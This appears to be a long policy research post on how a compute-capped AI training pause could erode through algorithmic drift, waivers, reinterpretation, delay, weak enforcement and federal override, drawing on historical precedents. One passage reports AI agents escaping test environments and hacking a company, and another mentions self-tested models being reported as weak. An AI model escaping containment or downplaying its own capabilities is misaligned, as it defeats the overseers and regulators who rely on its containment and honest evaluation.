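Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen collected more cases in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In *Layering and Drift*, a blog post about the book, Farrell (2005) pointed out that large programs are extremely hard to abolish in the United States because so many people can block the decision. An opponent who can't win a repeal therefore has good reason to try something quieter. *Three routes to pension reform* (2010) describes *layering*, in which legislators add new rules without abolishing the old ones, and *conversion*, in which officials put old rules to new uses.

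| Route | What changes | How it could happen to an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The world, while the text stays the same | Better methods bring dangerous capabilities below the cap |
| Layering | Legislators add rules beside the old ones | A fast-track license for "trusted" developers |
| Reinterpretation (a form of conversion) | Officials or courts give the same words a new meaning | Some kinds of training no longer count as training |
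| Waivers | Officials excuse particular companies | A defense contractor may do one large run |
| Delay | The start date moves | The cap waits for technical standards |
| Weak enforcement | Fewer violations lead to punishment | The inspectors lose half their budget |
| Override | A higher law displaces a lower one | Congress cancels a state's pause |

Drift is the only one of these that can happen without anyone making a decision, and it may be the biggest threat to a pause that limits computing power.

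### What a fixed cap would allow after three years

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that US bills often set their threshold at a high number of computing operations, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order used 10^26. Suppose a pause bans any training run above that number.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They combined 179 models' scores on 38 tests into one scale of capability, then separated the gains that came from more computation from those that came from better methods. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations when the pause begins will need far fewer three years later:

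10^26 / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

This is less than half a percent of what the law would still allow. A company that trained up to the cap in the third year would get a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^28 operations to train at the start.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. With computation held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year. So a cap on computation that left research alone might slow progress by a little under half. Over three years, models would still gain about 0.9 units, roughly the distance between the original GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3, which came out two years apart.

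Other estimates are lower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
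| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |

The last column also shows the benefit of a stricter cap. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, so drift would take roughly 15 to 40 months longer to bring the same capabilities under the cap.

The price of computation also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, a capability that costs $100 million to train at the start of a pause would cost about $1.7 million after three years. With sixfold gains, it would cost about $210,000. Inspectors who began by watching a few dozen large data centers would eventually have to watch thousands of small ones.

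Real models already provide some evidence of this. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. A cap of 10^26 operations at the beginning of 2026 would apparently have allowed Anthropic to make most of the models it released that year.

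### How far to trust the calculation

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all made by Meta, and their estimate of the yearly gain ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. A factor of 1 would mean no drift. They also assumed, but couldn't test, that methods improve at the same rate for small and large models.

The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the computation needed to match an existing capability might fall even faster. A commenter objected that the post's starting points included models such as Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation to make up for poor methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. That objection seems right, and it makes the sixtyfold figure a poor guide to how quickly anyone could match the best companies'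 best models.

A pause could also change how fast efficiency improves. Researchers often need a large run to find out whether a method that works on small models also works on big ones, so a ban on large runs might slow them down. But efficiency would be the only way for companies under a cap to improve their models, so they would assign more staff to it. AI systems that help with research could speed up this work further.

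Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" Claude models. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the most powerful ones may therefore have used more than 10^26 operations, in which case a cap would have stopped the models people worry about most. Whether drift defeats a pause depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows yet.

### Why nobody would update the number

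A legislature could keep up with drift by lowering the cap, but that would require a new law, and the inaction that protects a pause from repeal would also keep an outdated cap in place. At the 12% yearly rate of policy change in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, the cap would have a 68% chance (0.88³) of still being at its original level after three years.

Drift makes bank regulation stricter. As the economy grew, more banks crossed Dodd-Frank's fixed $50 billion asset threshold, so the banks had to ask Congress for relief. Drift would loosen a compute cap, so AI companies would only have to stop Congress from updating it.

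California has already had a smaller dispute of this kind. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An earlier version let the state's Attorney General update the definition of the companies it covered. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, a state department will send the legislature a yearly report with recommendations, starting by January 1, 2027.

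AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. By Kaplan's figure, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside this definition, though the governor signed the law only in September 2025. This has probably done little harm so far, since Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. The same threshold and method of updating would be a much more serious problem in a pause.

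### Waivers for small refineries

Since 2005 federal law has required American oil refiners to blend a quota of biofuel, mostly corn ethanol, into their fuel. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption if the quota would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship". The table shows how many exemptions the EPA originally granted for each year.

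| Year | Exemptions granted | Biofuel excused, in billions of gallons |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 2014 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 2015 | 7 | 0.29 |
| 2016 | 19 | 0.79 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1.82 |
| 2018 | 31 | 1.43 |

Congress didn't change the exemption during these years. The Trump administration, which took office in 2017, granted it more freely, although a court also ruled that year that the EPA's test for hardship was too strict. The exemptions for 2017 excused about 9% of the national quota, and the EPA didn't make other refiners cover the difference.

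Refineries qualified as small based on their own size, even if a large company owned them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Andeavor, one of the country's largest refining companies, had obtained exemptions for its three smallest plants. An AI law could keep large companies from qualifying this way by counting a company together with everything it owns or controls, as SB 53 does when it measures revenue.

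Whether a refinery got an exemption then depended heavily on who was president and which court heard the case. In 2022 the Biden administration reversed the 31 exemptions for 2018 and rejected all other pending requests. Courts threw out most of those decisions. In August 2025 the second Trump administration ruled on 175 requests and granted 140 in full or in part.

A biofuel quota cut by 9% still requires 91% of the original amount, but a waiver for one leading developer could defeat an AI pause.

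### Defense, medicine and safety research

A legislature that adopted a pause would be under pressure to exempt several kinds of work, including military work. The military would want an exemption in case an adversary kept developing AI. Supporters of a pause have good reason to worry about this exemption, because the companies best able to train a large model for the armed forces are the same ones the pause restrains, and the contracts would be secret. A developer could carry out its next large training run for the Defense Department and keep what its staff learned.

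Medical exemptions would often be harmless. A model trained only on protein structures won't take over the internet, although some biological models could help someone design a weapon. But companies could describe a general-purpose model as medical if doctors were among its users. An exemption would be safer if it depended on what the model can do rather than on who is meant to use it.

An exemption for safety research would be the hardest to refuse. The point of a pause is to give safety researchers time, and some of them will argue that they can't learn to control more powerful models without building one. They may be right about certain experiments. But existing models would remain available during a pause, and researchers are far from understanding them. Regulators could require applicants to show why they can't use an existing model.

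### What counts as training

From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Officials had to predict an experiment's result to decide whether the pause covered it, so the scope of the pause depended heavily on how they interpreted "reasonably anticipated."

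The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded them, later let 10 resume. Letting some of these resume was at least defensible, because they aimed to give mice MERS so that scientists could test treatments.

Another decision looks worse. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and offered to stop if a combined virus grew to more than ten times the level of the original. The NIH agreed. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one of the combined viruses became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH also said these viruses were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. EcoHealth,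 whose own work was in doubt, had proposed both the interpretation of the rule and the test for breaking it, and it was a small nonprofit with far fewer resources than an AI company.

AI companies would have many opportunities to make the same kind of argument. After a model's first training run on text, developers improve it through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on selected examples, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a cap of 10^26 operations applied only to the first run, a company could use 9 × 10^25 there and another 9 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It would comply with the law while using nearly twice the computation that legislators had in mind.

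SB 53 avoids this by adding up all the stages. But reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts, which is much the same process as answering a customer's question (*inference*). Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning, 80% of them to generate attempts. If it persuades the regulator that generating attempts is inference, only 8 × 10^25 operations count as training and the run is legal. The company could also train one model on text written by another. SB 53's definition doesn't clearly include the computation used to write that text.

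Companies can also get better answers by letting a finished model use more computation on each question, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. No definition of training covers this. A pause that tried to cover it would have to limit how people use AI products already on sale, and would lose much of its support.

### Delay

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission proposed a delay that November as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

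The package became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the duties until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

The companies had a fair case, because the technical standards that were supposed to explain how to comply weren't ready. Yet the Commission had known the deadline for two years, and industry experts sit on the committees that write the standards. The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images, which few companies wanted to defend in public.

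The main delay was 16 months. That is a minor problem in a law meant to last for decades, but it would remove 44% of a three-year pause with a fixed end date. During that time, companies could finish the models that legislators wanted to prevent. A cap that depended on standards nobody had written yet would invite requests for this kind of delay.

### Weak enforcement

While SB 53 was in the legislature, its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

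Suppose a forbidden training run would earn a company $5 billion and inspectors detect one such run in five. A company that cares only about money will obey if the fine is above $25 billion. If budget cuts leave the inspectors detecting one run in ten, the fine has to be above $50 billion, although the law hasn't changed. Fines this large could bankrupt many companies, so courts might hesitate to impose them. A regulator that could shut down the data center, or bar the company from selling the model, would depend less on catching every violation. An agency that relies on companies for its evidence may also not want to catch them.

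### A higher law overriding a lower one

Congress can override a state law with a federal one. After the Senate removed the ban on enforcing state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, supporters tried and failed to attach an override to that year's defense bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and putting some states' broadband funding at risk. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but lawsuits and lost funding can discourage states from passing AI laws.

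They haven't discouraged every state. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals to let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If adopted, the cap would come close to a pause in the state where many of the leading developers are based.

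Some members of Congress have also changed direction. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal "floor", which normally means a minimum that states may exceed. The industry has mostly wanted a ceiling. Amodei, too, has opposed a federal override of stricter state laws, but the Leading the Future network still supports one.

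A state's pause would be very vulnerable to this route, because a single federal law could end it without looking hostile to limits on AI. Companies could back a national cap of 10^27 operations if it replaced a California cap of 10^25, and their allies in Congress could truthfully say they had voted for a limit on AI. SB 53 has a better arrangement for incident reports, which lets companies follow a federal rule instead of California's only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

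No higher legislature can override a national pause. If the pause were created by treaty, however, Congress could release American companies from it by passing a later law, because American courts apply whichever is newer when a treaty and an act of Congress conflict. The United States would formally remain a member of the treaty.

### Does some flexibility keep a rule alive?

A pause with rigid rules could be repealed outright, because one blocked cancer project could become an argument against the whole pause. On this view, waivers and delays help a pause last by addressing the most sympathetic complaints early. The biofuel quota, for example, has lasted more than twenty years with its exemptions.

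California offers better evidence, which suggests that concessions made to pass a law can be temporary. After Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, supporters of SB 53 gave up a great deal, including independent audits, and he signed it. The weaker law then spread to other states, and Newsom's November 2026 proposals would require independent testing.

But the weaker law also didn't cover the first serious incident that tested it. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), possibly because legislators had narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. For example, the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Scott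 Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. Newsom also made his new proposals after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from tests, and a successful pause wouldn't provide such reminders of the risk.

The argument for flexibility is fairly strong for work that was never dangerous and weak for the largest training runs. A pause could exempt every hospital and university in the country without much risk if none of them trained a model near the frontier.

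### Comparing remedies

**Automatic updating** deals with drift most directly. The law could divide the cap by three every year unless the regulator published evidence that methods had improved more slowly. Inaction would then tighten the pause instead of loosening it, and companies would need a decision from the regulator to prevent that. If methods actually improved sixfold a year, the capability available at the cap would still grow. Over three years, it would grow as much as if computation had increased eightfold, compared with 216-fold under a fixed cap.

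Laws often adjust their thresholds automatically. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the vetoed bill would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation every year. But a falling cap works much better in a short pause than a long one. After six years, a cap of 10^26 operations would have fallen to about 1.4 × 10^23, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The rule would then restrict universities and small companies, which could become as useful to large developers trying to weaken it as small banks were to large banks in 2018.

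Capability tests would avoid the problem of computation by measuring what a model can do. Their main weakness is that nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained. A company could also test its own model halfheartedly and report that the model is weak.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls between the two. *Pretraining loss* is a score for how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Better methods reduce loss just as more chips do, so a limit on loss would loosen less over time than a limit on computation. However, Kaplan, who is open to the idea, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which companies could still use to improve their models. A pause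 could apply to any model that crosses either a compute limit or a loss limit. This would be harder to get around, but companies could then dispute both definitions.

**Public waiver records** cost little. The EPA began publishing regular figures on refinery exemptions only in 2018, after the large increase in exemptions had started. A pause agency could publish each request, decision and reason before a waiver takes effect, giving only a summary for secret military work. Publication doesn't guarantee restraint, though, since the EPA publicly granted 140 requests in 2025.

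Narrow exemptions limit how much waivers can weaken a pause, even when the public isn't paying attention. The law could list the permitted kinds of work and cap their combined computation, instead of using a general standard such as hardship. If exempt projects together could use no more than 10^25 operations a year, each new waiver would leave less computation for other applicants, giving them a reason to object.

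## Whether a pause would create its own defenders

Some laws last because they create defenders, people who would lose from repeal. The fifth premise of the erosion argument is that a pause would create too few defenders. Political scientists call a policy's effect on later politics *policy feedback*, and it can work against a policy as well as for it.

### How policies gain supporters and enemies

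Pierson (1993) explained in *When Effect Becomes Cause* that a policy can give a group something worth defending. After Congress made Civil War veterans' pensions more generous, the veterans organized to demand further increases.

A policy can also lead people to make plans that depend on it. Social Security pays today's retirees out of today's workers' contributions. If the government replaced it with private savings, one generation would have to pay for its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson thinks this is partly why President Reagan couldn't restructure the program. Britain's scheme for earnings-related pensions was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher shifted much of it to private pensions. A pause in its third year would be closer to the British case, because few people would have arranged their lives around it yet.

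Spending programs usually have recipients and are hard to end. Patashnik and Zelizer report in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that Christopher Berry and colleagues found a program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about 90% last a decade. A pause would have no such recipients.

Policies create opponents too. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulations that applied to many industries at once. Those regulations made executives more aware of their common interests, which they formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable to represent. A pause could have the same effect on AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, which currently disagree about a great deal.

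In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy can undermine itself. It can impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organized. Politicians can exploit voters' dislike of losses. And people can come up with alternatives that weren't available when the policy passed.

A 1988 law that expanded Medicare, the health program for older Americans, shows how fast this can happen. Retirees had to pay for the new benefits themselves, and the richest owed up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would owe $800, and support collapsed even among poorer retirees, who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the law about a year later. Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* emphasizes a more legitimate complaint, that wealthy retirees had to pay for coverage they already had.

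Nobody knows how common either kind of feedback is. Pierson admitted that the evidence consisted mostly of illustrative examples, and Patashnik and Zelizer quote a later complaint that researchers had mainly studied policies where feedback had appeared.

### Airlines, taxes and acid rain

The best evidence on laws that serve a diffuse interest comes from *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008), which follows six American reforms after they passed. Patashnik compares passing a reform to losing weight, which is easier than keeping it off. In his view, the most durable reforms break up the old alliances and give new groups a stake in the new system, rather than relying on the coalition that passed them.

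Airline deregulation did both. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress removed these controls and set a date for the board to close. After that, airlines had no agency to ask for protection from competitors. New airlines entered the market, and several old ones, including Braniff and Pan Am, went bankrupt. Many of the survivors rebuilt their networks around hubs, which required larger terminals and new computer systems, as Econlib's *Airline Deregulation* describes. These airlines had little reason to want officials to choose their routes again. Passengers, whom the reform was meant to benefit, barely had to organize.

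The Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the old interests in place. It cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for this by removing or limiting dozens of tax breaks. The companies and investors that lost the breaks stayed in business, and the same congressional committees could grant new ones under the same procedures. Kamarck reports that Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005. According to Mehrotra and Bayer (2019), in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*, the total cost of tax breaks fell from 8.7% of national output before the act to 6% in 1988, then rose to 7.5% by 2002, reversing a little over half of the reduction.

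Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Congress raised the top rate to 39.6% by 1993, mainly because of budget deficits, and that automatically made each deduction cost the government more. But the act also created nothing like the airlines' hubs, because companies can't build a business that depends on others not having tax breaks.

Patashnik's other example of success was the market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. A 1990 law capped emissions from power plants and gave their owners free permits, called allowances. A company that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances or save them. The allowances had value only while the cap existed, so owning them should have made companies defend it.

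That market collapsed a few years after Patashnik's book came out. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that allowance prices peaked at over $1,200 in 2005 and had fallen to $0.56 by 2012. Researchers had discovered that fine particles from these emissions did much more harm to human health than acid rain did to forests and lakes, but the law didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency lower the cap. The agency tried to cut emissions further with a separate rule. Several states and power companies sued, and in 2008 a court threw the rule out because it let companies trade freely across state lines. The agency's replacement set limits for each state, which left almost no demand for the national allowances.

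The owners of valuable assets couldn't save the market, and some power companies had joined the lawsuit that destroyed it. Power plants still met the restriction, emitting 5.1 million tons in 2010, well below the 8.95 million that the 1990 law allowed. To copy this for AI, a legislature could give companies tradable rights to a limited amount of computation. It should also let the regulator tighten the limit, because otherwise a later attempt to do so might end in court as well.

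A pause would resemble the tax act more than airline deregulation. It would stop one activity and leave the AI companies with their income from existing models, their staff and their lobbyists. An agency would also have to run the pause, and companies could always ask that agency for relief.

### Why DuPont turned against its own product

The best precedent for a pause is probably the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted most regulation for the next twelve years, but in September 1986 it supported international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty has since ended 99% of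 the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that DuPont's reasons were partly commercial. CFCs were no longer very profitable. Americans had largely stopped using them in aerosols in the 1970s, which left producers with spare capacity, and the price barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Refrigerator makers had little reason to fight, because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

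DuPont changed its position before the substitutes were ready. It had identified a leading candidate in 1976, but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s when the threat of regulation faded. Even in March 1988, company officials said alternatives for the most important uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. So a company can come to support a restriction when it has only a believable plan for a substitute.

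DuPont had reasons besides profit. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and strict American rules looked likely. DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. Any of these might have been enough, so we can't tell from this case how far profit alone would have moved the company.

Leading AI developers would find it much harder to follow DuPont's example. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all of theirs from AI. People who buy a refrigerator don't care which chemical cools it, but many AI customers want the most capable model they can get. A true substitute would be an equally capable model that people could reliably control, and once somebody knew how to build one, the reason for the pause would be gone. A company close to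 such a method might support a law requiring it, as DuPont did with CFC limits, but it would have no reason to want the pause to continue.

### Who would gain from a pause each year

Pierson suggests that feedback is strongest where few interest groups exist yet, because a small early advantage can grow. Some of the groups that might defend a pause hardly exist today.

| Group | What it would gain each year | Could it organize? | How would it want the pause to end? |
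|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Time, and any grants the law provides | Yes, though many work for AI companies | Well |
| Auditors | Fees for checking compliance, but fewer new models to test | Yes | With a law that requires audits |
| Monitoring firms | Contracts to inspect data centers and track chips | Yes, there would be few of them | Not at all, if their contracts end with it |
| Makers of permitted narrow AI | Cheaper chips and staff, and less competition from general models | Partly, because their products differ | Not at all, if general models would replace their products |
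| Workers spared displacement | Their wages | Mostly through unions and professional bodies | Late or never |
| Leading developers | Lower training costs, and a protected lead if the law freezes rivals | Yes, even alone | As soon as a better model would earn them more |

Auditors have less reason to support a pause than it might seem. The White House accord already calls for each company to have an outside auditor, so auditors can expect work without a pause. They would probably earn more if companies kept releasing models that needed testing. Makers of narrow AI have differing interests. A company that trains its own model to predict protein structures would benefit from a pause, but one that sells a legal assistant built on another company's general model would want that model to improve.

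Workers may have the most at stake, but they would struggle to recognize it. If a pause kept 1% of America's roughly 160 million workers from losing their jobs in a given year, 1.6 million people would have an excellent reason to defend it without knowing that it had saved their jobs. The leading developers know exactly what they would gain from a pause, but in the earlier example they had turned against even the most favorable kind by its third year.

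Monitoring firms could be more dependable defenders of a pause. Patashnik and Zelizer note that laws with diffuse benefits often build support, when they do, by paying somebody to provide a service. Suppose monitoring brings in $3 billion a year, a fifth of it profit, and one company earns half of that profit, or $300 million. If the company expects the pause to last ten more years, it has $3 billion at stake. The first $20 million lobbying campaign in the earlier example would be worth $30 million to this company, so it would pay for the campaign. It would spend a third as much as the AI companies, whereas 130 million households would spend nothing.

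However, if the company expects the pause to end in three years, it has only $900 million at stake. The first campaign would then be worth $9 million, and the company wouldn't pay for it. The firms most willing to fight for a pause would be those that expected it to last a long time, which is awkward for a policy that is meant to be temporary.

### Costs that grow

The benefits to these groups would stay roughly level from year to year, while some of the harms to everyone else would grow. Suppose frontier models would have led to one extra medical treatment a year, each saving 5,000 lives a year. A pause would then result in 5,000 preventable deaths in its first year and 25,000 in its fifth, for a total of 75,000 over the five years.

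Patients' groups already exist, have a great deal at stake, and have voters' sympathy. If they turned against a pause, it would face the first problem Jacobs and Weaver identify, losses for people who are already organized. Patients would not feel these losses for some time, though, because new drugs need years of trials. A treatment that would have been discovered in the first year of a three-year pause would probably not have reached patients until after the pause ended. Researchers could also keep using existing models and narrow ones, so patients would lose only what better general models would have added.

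Rivals outside the pause would become a bigger problem each year as well. In the first year a foreign model might be slightly worse than the best American one, but by the fourth it might be so much better that ordinary customers would notice the difference. The Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders by banning imports of CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and by giving poorer countries extra time to comply and, later, money. A similar ban on foreign AI would keep it from customers in the countries that had paused, but not from a rival's own armed forces or laboratories.

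The list of alternatives to a pause would also grow. Researchers would use the pause, as intended, to propose new tests and methods of control, and companies could present each one as a reason to switch to safety standards. Two-thirds of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey already preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Some of the researchers' proposals would be good enough to justify ending the pause, but it would take an expert to tell which.

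Premise 5 therefore looks mostly right for a decade-long pause. It matters less for a pause of two or three years, which would create few defenders but would also end before most of these costs were visible.

### Paying for useful defenders

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to ask whether a proposed law can pass and whether it will build support afterward. A useful defender of a pause would fight an early repeal but accept a justified ending.

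The legislature could start by paying people early. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937, but the original law delayed retirement benefits until 1942. Social Security lost ground to a rival program that paid immediately, and in 1939 Congress moved the first benefits up to 1940. A pause would have the same weakness if companies lost money at once and nobody received a grant or contract for three years.

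The money also has to be concentrated. In the 1960s the Model Cities program was meant to help about a dozen distressed cities, but to win votes Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. No city got enough money to make the program worth fighting for, and it was merged into another program within a few years. A few large safety institutes would probably defend a pause better than hundreds of universities with small grants.

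Safety researchers shouldn't lose their income when the pause ends. The government could put money into a fund when the pause begins and pay it out over 15 years, however long the pause lasted. Researchers could then say that a control method worked without putting themselves out of a job.

Monitoring firms need a different arrangement, because they are useful as defenders of the pause only if they would lose something from repeal. The law could promise them seven years of inspection work after the regulator certifies that development can safely resume, and nothing if Congress repeals the pause first. With three years of the pause left, the company in the example would again have $3 billion at stake in a repeal, so it would pay for a $20 million campaign. An immediate certification would cost it only $900 million, because the seven guaranteed years would start three years sooner. A campaign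 against certification would be worth $9 million to the company, so it wouldn't pay for one. It therefore wouldn't oppose a justified certification, but it probably wouldn't oppose a premature one either, and AI companies could buy its support for a repeal bill by keeping the inspections in it. Only people whose income didn't depend on the outcome, such as the researchers with a guaranteed fund, could be trusted to oppose both a premature certification and a repeal bill of that kind.

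Investment could also make a pause harder to reverse, as it did for the airlines. Once chipmakers had rebuilt their production lines for Krueger's "hardwired" pause, undoing it would take years and cost them money. This is the strongest form of lock-in anyone has proposed for a pause, but the pause would be just as hard to undo if researchers solved the problem early.

### A lobby for permanence

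People like Barnett, who fear a pause that never ends, could reasonably object that all of this creates a lobby for keeping the pause. Civil War pensions, for example, lasted until 2020, when the last recipient, a veteran's daughter, died. The ozone agreement is a less extreme example. Greenpeace complained in *Du Pont* that the chemical industry had used the agreement to protect its profits on replacement chemicals. Some of these also damaged the ozone layer, and developing countries could use them until 2040.

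But such lobbies can lose interest. In 2016 governments agreed to cut back another group of CFC replacements, which were warming the climate. Major producers supported the agreement because they had newer chemicals to sell. Monitoring firms might likewise accept the end of a pause if they had better-paid work to move to.

Congress can also set up a program so that it doesn't become entrenched. It created the Civilian Conservation Corps in 1933 to give jobs to unemployed young men, with short-term funding and no permanent agency behind it. When the Second World War removed the need, the program had no political base, and Congress ended it. A pause built this way would be as easy to end too soon as to end on time.

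How much of this risk to accept depends on whether the pause expires or continues by default. If it expires unless Congress renews it, supporters must keep winning votes and need active defenders, so even a self-interested lobby may be worth having. But if the pause continues until Congress ends it, a lobby for permanence would only have to block a bill, and lobbies are most effective at blocking bills.
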